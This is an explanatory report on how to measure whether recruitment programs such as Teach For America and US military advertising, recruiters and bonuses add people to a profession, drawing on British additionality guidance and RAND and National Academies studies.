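# Does Recruitment Add People to a Profession? Evidence from Teach For America, Military Recruiting and Similar Programs

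## What counts as an additional recruit

Recruitment programs try to bring people into professions that are short of them. Some advertise or pay bonuses, some award scholarships, and some select graduates and place them directly in jobs. Such programs exist for soldiers, teachers and scientists, and more recently for people who want to work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Organisers commonly report what share of their alumni now work in the field. Even if that share is 80%, the program may have had a large effect or none. Most people who apply to a teaching program, for example, want to teach, and many would have become teachers some other way.

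A program's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people and the same posts without the program. British officials call this difference additionality. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014) defines it as the extent to which an intervention makes something happen that would not have happened otherwise. The agency wrote the guide for housing and regeneration schemes, and the government has since withdrawn it, but the *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, still uses the guide's main terms.

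Much of the evidence on recruitment comes from two American institutions, Teach For America (TFA) and the US military. TFA is a nonprofit that selects mostly recent college graduates and places them for two years as teachers in schools serving low-income communities. It calls these teachers corps members, but the schools or districts employ and pay them. The military has relied on volunteers since conscription ended in 1973. It employs recruiters, advertises, and offers some applicants cash bonuses for signing multiyear contracts.

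### Four outcomes

A program might change four things: how many people join it, how many enter the profession by any route, how many stay, and the size or quality of the whole workforce. People often cite evidence about one of these as though it were evidence about another. Joining is the easiest to count because the organisers have a list of participants. But someone who turns down TFA and takes an ordinary teaching job has still entered the profession, and someone attracted by a bonus may leave as soon as the contract allows. The size or quality of the whole workforce can stay the same even when enrolment rises in every program in the field.

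The number of additional recruits also depends on when they are counted. Suppose a program leads someone to start teaching at 23 who would otherwise have started at 28. In a count two years later, that person would appear to be an additional entrant, meaning someone who would not have entered without the program. By ten years later, they would have been teaching anyway, although the schools did gain five years of work. The Homes and Communities Agency treats earlier activity as a separate kind of additionality, along with greater scale and better quality.

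### Relabelling and displacement

Relabelling means counting someone as a program's recruit when they would have entered the profession by another route. The official British term for activity that would have happened anyway is "deadweight". In one of the Homes and Communities Agency's examples, a scheme supports 200 training places, but a quarter would have existed without it, so 50 are deadweight and 150 are additional.

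What counts as relabelling depends on how broadly one defines the profession. If an advertisement persuades someone who was about to join the Navy to join the Army instead, the Army gains a soldier but the military as a whole does not.

Displacement happens when a recruit takes a post that another suitable person would otherwise have filled. Suppose a café has one vacancy, and a charity trains an unemployed person who had never considered café work. That person gets the job instead of a runner-up who would have done it just as well. The charity has changed the recruit's career, but the café has the same number of staff as it would have had anyway. If the recruit is better than the runner-up, the workforce improves without growing. But if the runner-up takes an otherwise unfilled job at another café, the trade does gain a worker.

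Displacement also grows with the size of the area examined. The Homes and Communities Agency reproduces evaluators' estimates for City Challenge, an English urban regeneration scheme of the 1990s. For jobs people got through its training projects, estimated displacement was 8% within the neighbourhoods it covered, 31% across the local district and 80% across the United Kingdom. The scheme largely moved opportunities to poor areas, as intended. Similarly, a school district that recruits hard may be hiring teachers who would otherwise have worked in the next district, and a count within its own borders would not show the next district's loss.

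Official advice about the whole economy uses "additional" in a different sense. The UK government tells analysts to assume that any job a proposal creates will go to someone who vacates another job, unless they have compelling evidence otherwise. On that view, gaining a teacher may mean losing an accountant. This is a real downside of recruitment, but it does not reduce the number of teachers, so the calculation below excludes it.

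### The net-additions formula

Relabelling and displacement combine in a short formula:

**Net additions = N × (p1 − p0) × (1 − d)**

Here N is the number of participants, p1 is the share of them in the profession afterwards, p0 is the share who would have been there anyway, and d is the share of additional entrants who displace someone equally suitable.

If 80 of 100 participants later work in the profession, p1 = 0.8. If 50 of the 100 would have worked in it without the program, p0 = 0.5 and there are 30 additional entrants. If two thirds of those 30 displace someone equally suitable, d = 2/3 and the program has added 100 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 10 people to the profession.

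The formula simplifies the Homes and Communities Agency's equation. The agency takes the total with the intervention and reduces it for displacement. It also adjusts for benefits that go to outsiders, for firms that swap one worker for another to collect a subsidy, and for knock-on spending. It then does the same for the case without the intervention and subtracts that result from the first. Without the other adjustments, and with the same displacement rate in both cases, the example becomes 80 × 1/3 minus 50 × 1/3, which is again 10.

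That assumption of equal rates may not hold. Suppose the program sends its people to schools with vacancies that hardly anyone else wants, so that only a quarter of the 80 displace another teacher. Without the program, the 50 who would have taught anyway would have competed for popular posts, and two thirds of them would have displaced someone. The gain is then 80 × 3/4 minus 50 × 1/3, or about 43, which is more than the 30 people whose choice of profession the program changed. So a program can enlarge a workforce partly by changing where its members work, and the simple formula would understate its effect here.

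Cost per recruit depends on who is counted as a recruit. If the program spent $1 million, the cost is $12,500 for each of the 80 alumni in the profession, about $33,000 for each of the 30 additional entrants, and $100,000 for each of the 10 net additions.

These are averages over the whole program. An organisation deciding whether to expand needs the marginal cost per recruit, which is the extra spending needed to gain one additional entrant. If spending another $300,000 raises the number of additional entrants from 30 to 35, the marginal cost is $60,000, nearly twice the average of $33,000. Marginal cost can be much higher than the average if the people who were easiest to persuade have already joined.

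### Estimating who would have entered anyway

Researchers can measure p1 from employment records or a survey. They cannot observe p0, because the participants did take part, so they estimate it from other people, places or periods.

In a randomised trial, a lottery decides which applicants receive an offer. Winners and losers are therefore alike on average, even in unrecorded traits such as determination, so the share of losers who enter the profession estimates p0. With 400 qualified applicants for 200 places, if 160 winners and 100 losers are in the field five years later, p1 − p0 is 0.3. It is hard to show a television advertisement to one person but not the neighbours, so experimenters may randomise whole regions instead. The UK government's evaluation manual, the *Magenta Book* (2026), warns that small samples can lead researchers to miss a real effect or report one that does not exist.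 A lottery among applicants also leaves out people who never applied but entered the profession because they had heard of the program. Some losers may join a rival program. They belong in p0, which measures what happens without an offer from this program, but the result then understates how many people the profession would lose if all such programs closed together.

Many selective programs don't hold a lottery but score their applicants and admit those above a cut-off. Regression discontinuity compares applicants who scored just above the cut-off with near misses, whom the program rejected with scores just below it. The two groups differ little, so researchers can use the later careers of near misses to estimate p0. The annex to the UK government's *Magenta Book* traces the method to a 1960 study in which Thistlethwaite and Campbell compared students who had barely won a merit scholarship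 with students who had barely missed one. Comparing all winners with all losers would have credited the scholarship with the effects of the winners' greater ability. The method needs plenty of applicants near the cut-off, and the comparison fails if selectors nudge their favourites over it. Its estimate holds only near the cut-off. The highest scorers might have entered the profession anyway, or they might have had so many other offers that the program was decisive, and data on near misses can't show which. But applicants near the cut-off are the ones who matter to an organisation thinking of adding ten places.

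When no lottery or cutoff determined who took part, researchers compare changes over time and across places. A simple before-and-after count can mislead because some of the change might have happened anyway. In one example from the Homes and Communities Agency, an area grows from 8,000 jobs to 20,000 under a scheme but would have reached 15,000 without it, so only 5,000 of the 12,000 new jobs are additional. Difference-in-differences uses a second area to estimate the change that would have happened anyway. If enlistments rise from 1,000 to 1,300 in a region that received extra recruiters, and from 1,000 to 1,200 in a region that did not, the estimated effect is 100 enlistments. This assumes that enlistments would have risen equally in both regions without the extra recruiters. The comparison would be unreliable if a factory closed in one region, or if a commander sent recruiters to places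 where interest was already growing. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before the recruiters arrived, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without them.

The easiest approach is to ask participants what they would have done without the program. This self-reported counterfactual needs no comparison group and covers the strongest participants as well as the borderline ones. But participants are guessing, and gratitude or pride may bias their answers. In City Challenge, evaluators asked both project managers and beneficiaries about deadweight, meaning what would have happened anyway. According to the Homes and Communities Agency's summary, managers' answers implied 31% deadweight on average and beneficiaries' answers 17%. Managers' answers implied more deadweight than beneficiaries' for housing (41% against 10%) but less for business support (15% against 36%),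 and the two groups nearly agreed on training. Because the gap varies in both size and direction, no standard correction would turn such answers into a reliable p0.

Survey estimates are also less reliable when some people do not reply, and this affects p1 as well. If 60 of 100 alumni reply and 48 of those 60 work in the field, the organisers can report that 80% of respondents do, but the true share of all alumni could be anything from 48% to 88%.

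### Measuring displacement

Few of these designs measure displacement (d), because they track participants and a comparison group. The people displaced may never have heard of the program, such as an applicant who lost a teaching post to a participant.

Displacement can distort even a well-run trial. Suppose 400 people are competing for 200 posts, all of which would be filled without the program. The program picks 200 of these people by lottery and trains them, and they win 120 of the posts, leaving 80 for the other 200. Researchers would find 60% of the trained group and 40% of the untrained group in the profession. They would credit the program with 40 additional entrants, although the number of filled posts would still be 200. The UK government lists the possibility that the control group may be affected among the limits of randomised trials.

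Studies that count everyone working in a region come closer to the net figure, because a post that passes from one local candidate to another leaves the total unchanged, but they still leave out people who would have come from outside the region. Vacancy records can also help in estimating d, which may be close to zero where employers have posts they cannot fill and close to one where dozens of qualified people apply for each opening.

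Without such data, analysts use assumed values. The Homes and Communities Agency suggests 25% for low displacement, 50% for medium and 75% for high, but considers a default figure inadequate unless the analyst has considered whether it fits the case. For the program with 30 additional entrants and a $1 million budget, assuming 75% displacement instead of 25% cuts the net additions from 22.5 to 7.5 and raises the cost of each from about $44,000 to about $133,000.

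## Military advertising and enlistment

The US armed services spent more than $600 million on recruiting advertising in 2007, 150% more than in 1999, according to *The Cost-Effectiveness of Military Advertising* (Dertouzos 2009). James Dertouzos led much of the research on its effects while at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does many studies for the Department of Defense. Nobody can tell which recruits enlisted because of a commercial, so advertising is harder to evaluate than a program with a list of participants. Researchers have to compare enlistment in places and months with different amounts of advertising.

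### Why a simple comparison misleads

*Is Military Advertising Effective?* (Dertouzos and Garber, 2003) points out that some services have at times sent extra advertising money to areas where recruiters were struggling. Anyone who simply compared areas would then find the most advertising where recruiting was weakest, and might wrongly conclude that advertising discourages enlistment. Such comparisons can also overstate the effect of advertising. Private companies, for example, often set their advertising budgets as a share of sales, so high sales lead to heavy advertising even if the advertisements have no effect.

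*DoD Advertising Mix Test* (Carroll, 1987) describes two more problems with the military's records. Advertising and the number of recruiters often rose together, which made their effects hard to separate, and budgets changed too little from year to year to allow much comparison.

Recruiters' reactions can also hide an effect of advertising. If a campaign makes more people willing to enlist, recruiters who are already meeting their quotas may reduce their effort instead of signing up the extra candidates.

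### Army advertising, 1981–84

Dertouzos, Polich and colleagues (1989), in *Recruiting Effects of Army Advertising*, followed 66 recruiting areas month by month from July 1981 to June 1984. They used unplanned variation in advertising. National commercials reached more young people in some areas because viewing habits differed, and local Army offices chose their own newspapers and radio stations. The researchers compared each area with itself a year earlier, which removed permanent differences between areas, and adjusted for unemployment, wages, bonuses, quotas and the number of recruiters. They counted high-quality recruits, the military's term for high school graduates who score in the upper half of its aptitude test.

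Doubling television advertising for a month raised high-quality enlistments that month by 2.3%. Doubling magazine advertising raised them by 2.2%, network radio by 0.9% and daily newspapers by 0.5%. Local radio received more than half of the local advertising budget but had no detectable effect.

Both those percentages and the spending behind them were small. In an average area, the Army spent about $16,600 a month on television and signed 71 high-quality recruits. Doubling that spending would bring in 1.64 more recruits (2.31% of 71), at about $10,100 each. The Army spent only $3,069 a month per area on magazines, and doubling that would bring in 1.55 more recruits, at about $2,000 each. The margins of error were wide, with the television estimate ranging from about $7,300 to $16,300 per recruit.

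These costs count only enlistments in the month the advertisement appeared. The researchers estimated that the effect shrank by 42% each month, so a campaign eventually produced about 2.4 times as many enlistments as in its first month. That would cut the cost per recruit from television advertising to roughly $4,200. However, their formula allowed the effect only to fade towards zero, so it could not detect a later dip in enlistments. Such a dip would occur if an advertisement had merely persuaded people to sign in March instead of June.

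Dertouzos and colleagues estimated the marginal cost of a high-quality recruit at $5,000 to $6,000 for the Army's whole mix of media. But their data covered only the Army, so they could not distinguish recruits who would otherwise have joined the Navy from those who would have stayed civilians.

### Two field experiments

*The Navy Enlistment Marketing Experiment* (1985), by Vincent Carroll and colleagues, reports the results of a year-long experiment that was part of research begun in 1978. The experimenters deliberately changed the number of Navy recruiters and the amount of advertising, so they knew why each varied. The number of recruiters made a significant difference. Some kinds of advertising worked and others did not, and the effects of those that worked varied widely. The Navy's marketing also enlarged the total market for enlistments, so the Navy was not simply taking recruits from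 the other services. However, that finding covers recruiters and advertising together, so it does not show how much of the growth came from advertising.

A larger experiment, the Advertising Mix Test, covered all four services. In 1981 the Congressional Budget Office had suggested saving money by spending more on joint advertising, which promotes military service in general, and less on each service's own advertisements. The services objected, and the Department of Defense commissioned the test to settle the question. Carroll, at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Center for Applied Research, led it from October 1983 to September 1984.

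Researchers sorted television markets into four groups with similar enlistment rates, unemployment and interest in military service, then randomly assigned each group a different advertising budget. To vary national advertising by place, agencies removed some network commercials from certain markets and bought extra local slots in others. Random assignment could do little to even out differences among only four groups, so the test depended on how well the researchers had matched them.

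The original plan had nine combinations of budgets. Kwinn and Davis (2000), in *An Evaluation of Joint and Service-Specific Advertising Efficiency for Military Recruitment*, report that the services refused to allow low spending on both kinds of advertising in any area, because they believed recruiters there could not meet their targets. That combination would have been the most useful for measuring the overall effect of advertising.

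The table gives the four remaining budgets, scaled up to what they would have cost nationally. The last column compares the number of high school seniors and graduates who applied to enlist under each budget with the number in the control areas, after adjusting for recruiters, unemployment and other local conditions.

| Areas | Services' own advertising | Joint advertising | Actual spending per man aged 17–21 | Applicants relative to control |
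|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | $68 million | $16 million | $6.80 | – |
| Less joint advertising | $68 million | $4 million | $5.37 | 10% fewer |
| Less service advertising | $15 million | $16 million | $3.96 | 12% more |
| Less service, more joint | $15 million | $40 million | $6.77 | 2% fewer |

The areas with the least advertising attracted the most applicants, and signed contracts followed much the same pattern. Carroll concluded that advertising had contributed very little, if anything, in the first year, and that the department could spend less on it without harming recruitment. In July 1986 the Deputy Secretary of Defense reviewed the findings and decided to cut the total advertising budget by 25% for fiscal years 1988 to 1991.

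Enlistments fell in every group during the test year as the economy improved, including in the control areas, where budgets stayed the same. Without those areas, a before-and-after comparison would have made the budget cuts look responsible for the decline.

Even so, the results are hard to explain as an effect of advertising. Spending was 42% below the control level in the areas that did best and 21% below it in the areas that did worst. Carroll thought the share going to joint advertising might explain this. Or the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. The Navy and the joint program had cut their budgets in most of the control markets, so the analysts kept only those that still had full funding. The control group shrank from 76% of the country's young men to 16%, and according to Kwinn and Davis it lost most of its original balance.

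Charnes, Cooper and colleagues argued in *Critique of FY 1984 Advertising Mix Test* (1986) that the evidence did not support the conclusions about budgets. Kwinn and Davis later found that the areas assigned more joint advertising also had 5 to 15 times as many efficiently run recruiting units. After they adjusted for this, the services' own advertising did better than joint advertising. Kwinn and Davis worked at West Point on a project for the Army's recruiting command, and the Army had more to lose than any other service from a shift to joint advertising.

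Dertouzos (1989), in *The Effects of Military Advertising*, analysed the same test and found that extra advertising did generally bring the services modest gains in recruits. *Determining Optimal Levels of Advertising and Recruiting Resources*, a National Academies review of research on enlistment, lists the estimates for each service. A 10% increase in a service's own advertising raised high-quality enlistments by about 0.7% in the Air Force and 0.3% in the Army, and by practically nothing in the Navy and the Marine Corps.

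Carroll compared yearly results across 72 markets, while Dertouzos used monthly spending by each service. Monthly data offer many more comparisons, but advertisers chose some of the monthly variation themselves, which the experiment was meant to prevent. The National Academies committee judged that flaws in the test's design limited the usefulness of its data.

### The S-shaped response curve

By 1993 the military was advertising much less. Dertouzos and Garber calculate that the purchasing power of its advertising budget had fallen by about 60% since 1986. In studying the years 1993 to 1997, they allowed for the possibility that a small budget achieves almost nothing. People may need to see a message several times before it affects them, and after enough repetitions they stop responding to it. In the later study of 2002–04, Dertouzos wrote this relationship as:

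**enlistments = k / (1 + exp(5 − u × Ads))**

Here Ads is the amount of advertising, k is the largest number of enlistments that advertising could add, and u determines how quickly the curve climbs. The term exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. With no advertising, the formula gives less than 1% of k. The curve reaches half of k, and is steepest, when u × Ads equals 5.

Suppose a campaign could add at most 10,000 enlistments and would add half of them by spending $50 million, so u is 0.1 for every $1 million.

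| Annual spending | Enlistments added | Cost of each enlistment gained from the last $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 759 | about $36,000 |
| $50 million | 5,000 | about $5,900 |
| $75 million | 9,241 | about $5,900 |
| $100 million | 9,933 | about $36,000 |

On this curve, marginal cost falls at first, though it often rises as a program grows. An organisation that tried a $25 million campaign would see poor results and might cancel it, even though the next $25 million would have brought in recruits at a sixth of the cost per recruit. Dertouzos and colleagues warned in 1989 that advertising may show no effect because the budget is too small or because it is too large, and either could have happened in the Advertising Mix Test.

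Dertouzos and Garber concluded that the services had been spending too little on advertising in the mid-1990s. One more enlistment cost about $26,000 through advertising, about $15,600 through additional recruiters and more than $70,000 through higher military pay. They estimated that if the advertising budget had been twice as large, one more enlistment through advertising would have cost less than $6,000.

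That last estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve, and the evidence for that shape is weak. The number 5 in the formula above is fixed in advance, so the data can determine how high and how steep the curve is, but not whether a threshold exists. When Dertouzos and Garber tried to fit the 1990s data for separate services and separate media, they could not get sensible results, so they had to combine all services and use simpler assumptions about timing. The National Academies committee called the S-curve the most plausible form in the recruiting literature but wanted more work to check that it fits better than the alternatives.

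The committee's review also shows how much the choice of curve may affect cost estimates. Warner, Simon and Payne used the same advertising records with a simpler curve that has no threshold, and put the marginal cost of an Army recruit at about $10,700 at 1997 budgets. Dertouzos and Garber's model implied about $37,000 for a high-quality male recruit across all services at 1993–97 budgets. Some of that gap may come from comparing the Army with the whole military, but a planner choosing between advertising and recruiters could reach opposite decisions from the two figures.

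### The 2002–04 estimates

Dertouzos linked the number of contracts signed each month at individual Army recruiting stations in 2002–04 to 46 factors. Three of these were advertising on general television, on cable channels with minority audiences, and in other national media, mainly magazines. The amount of national advertising varied between stations because their local audiences differed.

The estimates imply that a budget of about $60 million brought the Army nearly 13,000 additional contracts a year, an increase of almost 11%. The average cost was roughly $4,600 per additional contract, but the marginal cost was about $10,000 because 80% of the money went to television, which was approaching saturation.

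The figure of 13,000 is probably too high, because it was calculated as if the Army spread its spending evenly over the year. But spending fell below the effective level in some months and passed the saturation point in others. When Dertouzos used the actual monthly pattern, the estimated increase dropped to 6.7%, which would be closer to 8,000 contracts.

The effect of additional spending differed greatly among the three kinds of advertising. Television needed more than $30 million a year before it had much effect. Magazines reached half of their maximum effect with less than a third of the spending that television needed to reach half of its own, but their maximum was less than half as high. According to the RAND simulations, the Army could have raised its gain in contracts from 10.7% to 13.6% by moving money from television and minority cable into magazines. After that change, another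 $12 million would have increased contracts by less than 1%.

### What one more recruit costs

The marginal costs from the three periods are as follows, in the dollars of the time.

| Method | Early 1980s | 1993–97 | 2002–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $6,000 | $26,000 | $10,000 |
| Recruiters | $5,400 | $15,600 | $15,000 |
| Enlistment bonuses | $16,000 | – | over $90,000 |

The early 1980s column gives the cost of a high-quality male recruit, while the 2002–04 column gives the cost of any Army contract. High-quality recruits are harder to attract, so comparing the same kind of recruit would probably show a steeper rise. Inflation, however, makes the rise look larger. Consumer prices rose by 47% between 1986 and 1997 alone, according to Dertouzos and Garber, so much of the increase in the cost of advertising between the first and last columns reflects a general rise in prices. Inflation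 cannot explain much of the increase in the cost of bonuses, which rose more than fivefold.

Bonuses were the most expensive of the three methods in both periods with estimates, mainly because the services also pay them to people who would have enlisted anyway. The ranking of advertising and recruiters by cost is less certain. The difference was not statistically significant in the early 1980s, recruiters were cheaper in the mid-1990s, and advertising was cheaper by 2002–04. If the S-curve is right, there is no fixed ranking, because the cost of an additional recruit through advertising depends on how much the services already spend on it.

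All these costs are per signed contract. They don't account for whether the recruit completed training or stayed in the military, or for any lasting effect of the advertising on the military's reputation.

### Competition between the services

One way to test whether advertising adds people to the military is to measure how many recruits each service draws from the others. If that number is large, a service's own estimate of its additional recruits will exaggerate how many people joined the military because of advertising.

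In the Advertising Mix Test of the 1980s, Dertouzos found that one service's gains from advertising did not come at the expense of the others, and that its advertising apparently helped them. Dertouzos and Garber add that this was true of Army and Air Force advertising in particular. For example, someone might start thinking about military service because of an Army commercial, then talk to several recruiters and choose the Navy. On this evidence, counting only the Army's additional recruits would understate the effect of its advertising on enlistment across the military.

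In the 2002–04 data, the other services' television advertising drew recruits away from the Army and offset about half of the Army's gain from its own ads. Dertouzos estimated that if all the services spent more, and the Army spent its share efficiently, the Army could keep about 70% of its gain.

The estimate measures how many recruits the Army lost to the other services' commercials, so it does not mean that half of the people the Army attracted would otherwise have joined another service. The data were too poor to estimate how many recruits each of the other services lost to the Army's commercials. To check for overall growth, Dertouzos also analysed contracts for all the services combined. Advertising accounted for nearly 40,000 of them a year, and another $100 million would have brought in almost 20,000 more. So advertising did more than move recruits from one service to another. But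 the separate estimates, 13,000 for the Army and almost 14,000 for the other services, add up to only about 27,000. Spillovers between services or errors in either model might explain some of the difference.

Conditions changed between the two studies. In the early 1980s the Army accounted for about two thirds of the services' own advertising, and the joint program spent another $15 million to $20 million a year promoting military service in general. By the late 1990s the joint program had almost disappeared, and by 2003 the Air Force and the Marine Corps had greatly increased their advertising. When several services are already reaching the same teenagers, an extra commercial may affect which one they choose more than whether they enlist. The invasion of Iraq had also made recruits more likely to be sent to war.

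The difference could also come from missing data. According to the RAND briefing, Dertouzos had no information on bonuses for the Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, and only rough estimates of their recruiter numbers in each area. The database that supplied those estimates also covered the Army, where its figures had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true numbers. If the Navy hired more recruiters and raised bonuses while buying more television advertising, the estimated effect of its commercials would include recruits the Army lost because of the other two changes. Dertouzos acknowledges that such gaps could exaggerate the effect of television.

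Neither study establishes a general rate of relabelling between services. The experiment had planned variation, but its groups were badly matched. Although the later study had far more observations, its data on the Army's rivals were poor. The evidence that military marketing increases total enlistment is stronger, because the Navy's own experiment also found this effect.

### How the military measures its advertising

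The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, examined military advertising when the total recruiting budget was approaching $4 billion a year. Its report, *Military Recruiting*, recommended that the Department of Defense set clear, measurable objectives for its advertising, develop ways to measure whether the advertising meets them, and use the results to decide how much to spend.

The GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented, citing the department's research on models of advertising, the work of the National Academies committee, and a contract with RAND to study how best to evaluate advertising. All three are research projects, whereas the auditors had asked for objectives and for measures that managers would use routinely.

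The advertising data were still incomplete in the 2009 study. When Dertouzos checked the records supplied by the services against their official budgets, only the television records came close to matching. Internet advertising and sponsored events, such as promotions at car races, made up about 30% of spending, but the records were too incomplete to estimate their effect. Dertouzos warned that further research would achieve little unless the department and the services committed to collecting better data, including accurate local figures on recruiters and audience figures for online advertising.

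## Military recruiters, quotas and referral payments

Everyone who enlists in the military goes through a recruiter, even if an advertisement first interested them. Recruiters collect names, or leads, from advertisements, referrals, purchased lists, school visits and social media. In 2019 the average Army recruiter contacted about 170 leads for each person who enlisted, according to a review of recruiting research by Gilroy, Clelan and colleagues (2020) for CNA, a nonprofit research organisation. Applicants take an aptitude test and a medical examination, and staff check their citizenship and criminal record. After signing a contract, a recruit may wait up to a year for a training place, and the recruiter has to keep them from dropping out in the meantime.

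Most people who enlist had not expected to. Asch's RAND review, *Navigating Current and Emerging Army Recruiting Challenges* (2019), cites surveys from around 2000 in which about 8% of young people said they would definitely or probably serve. Of that group, 39% went on to enlist, compared with 7% of everyone else. Because the second group was so much larger, it supplied about two thirds of recruits. Recruiters may not have persuaded all of them, since people also enlist after losing a job or dropping out of college. The other third of recruits had already expected to join, so they are the most likely to have enlisted regardless of what recruiters did.

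### Quotas and effort

The Army gives recruiters, or whole recruiting stations, monthly quotas for high-quality recruits and for recruits in total. A recruiter's career depends on meeting them, but if recruiters exceed a quota, commanders may set a higher one next time. Asch quotes a saying among recruiters, "Make mission, go fish'in," which means to ease off once the quota is met.

Quotas also affect which people recruiters pursue. Polich, Dertouzos and Press at RAND estimated that signing a high-quality recruit takes three to four times as much effort as signing a lower-quality one. But an old Army award scheme gave only twice as many points for a high-quality recruit, so recruiters could earn points faster by signing lower-quality ones. Asch and a colleague found that people who signed at the end of the recruiting month, when recruiters were rushing to meet quotas, were 40% more likely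 to need a waiver of the entry standards.

To allow for this behaviour, researchers in the 1980s began using a model that the National Academies review writes as:

**H = f(X, R, L, E)**

H is the number of high-quality enlistments, and L is the number of other enlistments. X stands for local conditions such as unemployment and civilian wages, R for recruiting resources, including the number of recruiters, and E for recruiters' effort. Earlier models included only X and R, which amounted to assuming that enlisting other recruits took none of a recruiter's time. In the newer model, H falls as L rises if everything else stays the same.

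Researchers can't observe E directly, so they assume that it depends on how enlistments compare with quotas, and that recruiters work less hard the further they are ahead of quota.

Suppose a recruiter has a quota of 10 high-quality contracts and spends 20 hours on each. The Army then introduces a bonus that makes applicants easier to persuade, so each contract takes only 16 hours. The recruiter could now sign 12 people in the same 200 hours, but might instead sign 10 and work 160 hours. The bonus would then appear to have had no effect, because the number of contracts didn't change. Alternatively, the recruiter might use the spare 40 hours to sign 10 other applicants, who take about 4 hours each. Total enlistment would double, but the number of high-quality recruits, which the bonus was meant to raise, would stay the same.

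Real recruiters ease off less abruptly. Using data from a trial of enlistment bonuses, the RAND researchers estimated that a 10% increase in the supply of willing high-quality applicants reduces recruiters' effort by 2.8%, unless quotas rise as well. They concluded that the Army would get only 72% of the potential increase in recruits. (If effort responds to contracts actually signed, as it does in their equations, the figure is about 78%.) The decline is gradual partly because recruiters' results vary widely. Even in battalions that beat their high-quality quota by 40% or more, about half of the recruiters missed their own.

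The researchers corrected for this by estimating what the bonus would achieve if recruiters' effort stayed constant. That estimate is useful to a commander who can raise quotas at the same time, but it isn't the number of people who enlisted because of the bonus, since it doesn't account for those who would have signed up but never heard from a recruiter.

Rewards for staff can also have large effects. In an older study by Asch and a colleague, Army counselors who matched applicants to jobs received award points for filling priority jobs. Five extra points, which cost almost nothing, raised enlistment in those jobs by 39%, while a cash bonus for the recruit raised it by 17%. However, the study measured how many recruits chose one Army job over another, so it is weak evidence of whether more people joined.

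### What one more recruiter adds

The table shows estimates for the Army that Asch collected. The first three come from the economists Simon and Warner, and the last two from RAND.

| Period | Rise in high-quality enlistments from 10% more recruiters |
|---|---|
| 1989–97 | 4.1% |
| 1989–2003 | 5.3% |
| 1996–2005 | 4.7% |
| 2000–08 | 5.7–6.3% |
| 2012–15 | 1.5–6.0% |

In all of these estimates, enlistments rise by a smaller percentage than the number of recruiters. The National Academies review uses figures from the late 1990s to show how this raises the cost of additional recruits. A recruiter then signed about 10 high-quality recruits a year and cost about $45,000, or $4,500 per recruit. If 10% more recruiters bring in 5% more recruits, each new recruiter adds 5 people rather than 10, and each additional recruit costs $9,000. At the low end of the 2012–15 range, a new recruiter would add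 only 1.5 people for every 10 that the average recruiter signs.

Later cost estimates are much higher. RAND's *U.S. Military's Increased Use of Bonuses Has Improved Recruitment and Retention* (2010) estimates that one additional Army recruit costs $33,200 through recruiters, $44,000 through bonuses and $57,600 through higher basic pay.

New recruiters typically sign few people or none in their first six months, according to the National Academies review. Their results improve over the next year and a half, then decline as they prepare to return to their usual military job. This may be why cutting recruiters affects enlistments more than adding them does. Gilroy and colleagues cite a study in which 10% more recruiters raised high-quality enlistments by 4.1% to 4.7%, while 10% fewer reduced them by 5.6% to 6.2%. An Army that cuts recruiters when recruiting is easy and adds the same number when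 it is hard will not immediately regain its earlier recruiting capacity.

The wide range for 2012–15 comes partly from quotas. Additional recruiters achieved more when the Army raised the quota per recruiter as it hired them. If it divides the same total among more recruiters, each can ease off sooner. But quotas work less well when they are too hard to reach. Around 2000, the Army switched from quotas for individual recruiters to quotas for whole stations at different times in different places, which let Dertouzos and Garber compare the two. Station quotas raised the number of high-quality contracts by about 8% overall, but individual quotas did better where targets were very easy or very hard.

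Whether hiring more recruiters saves money depends on the economy. *Recruiting Strategies to Support the Army's All-Volunteer Force* (Orvis, Garber and colleagues, 2016) modelled the cheapest way to meet a fixed recruiting goal, with each recruiter costing $118,000 a year. The model assumed diminishing returns, with recruiters beyond the 9,664th bringing in no additional enlistees. That limit was well above the number of recruiters the Army had recently employed. With unemployment at 8%, hiring more recruiters raised the total cost of meeting the goal. At 6.5% or 5%, it lowered the cost if the Army also had time to plan its television advertising. If the Army had to act quickly and rely on bonuses, hiring more recruiters still lowered the cost at 6.5% but not at 5%, where the only option tested that saved money was relaxing the rules on who could enlist.

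Some of the people an added recruiter signs would otherwise have joined another service. Gilroy and colleagues cite an estimate that when a new Navy recruiter signs 10 high-quality people, the Army loses about 3. If the profession is military service as a whole, then on this estimate the recruiter adds only about 7 people to it.

### Where the Army places its recruiters

Apart from the Navy's experiment around 1980, which deliberately varied the number of recruiters, nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary records. Commanders do not place recruiters at random, so a simple comparison between areas can overstate or understate the effect of recruiters, as it can with advertising.

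Estimates of how much recruiters increase enlistment can vary widely with the method used. In the National Academies review, the estimated effect of a 10% increase in recruiters ranges from 0.9% to 16.5% more high-quality enlistments, with an average of 5.5%. The highest estimate comes from a study of the Army in 1980 and 1981 that did not adjust for permanent differences between areas. Another study of the same months did adjust for them and estimated an increase of about 3% for the Army. Studies that make this adjustment have generally found smaller effects, which suggests that recruiters tend to be in places where recruiting is easier.

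The adjustment cannot account for local changes such as a factory closure, so researchers also include local unemployment. But a commander may know things about a town that don't appear in any statistics.

Orvis and colleagues rejected the ordinary studies of bonuses because the Army raises bonuses when recruiting is going badly, and used the results of the bonus trial instead. For recruiters they had to rely on the ordinary studies, even though the Army also tends to add recruiters in bad years. The average of around 5% is therefore reasonable only as a rough guide. It could be biased in either direction, and the true figure may differ from place to place.

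### The National Guard's referral payments

In 2005 the Army National Guard, a mostly part-time force organised by state, was almost 17,000 soldiers short, according to Federal News Network (2015). It began paying people to find recruits through the Recruiting Assistance Program. Guard soldiers and civilians could sign up as "recruiting assistants" with Docupak, the marketing company that ran the program. They received $2,000 to $7,500 for each person they brought in who enlisted and went on to basic training. The Army Reserve and the regular Army later started their own versions, and the total cost reached about $459 million.

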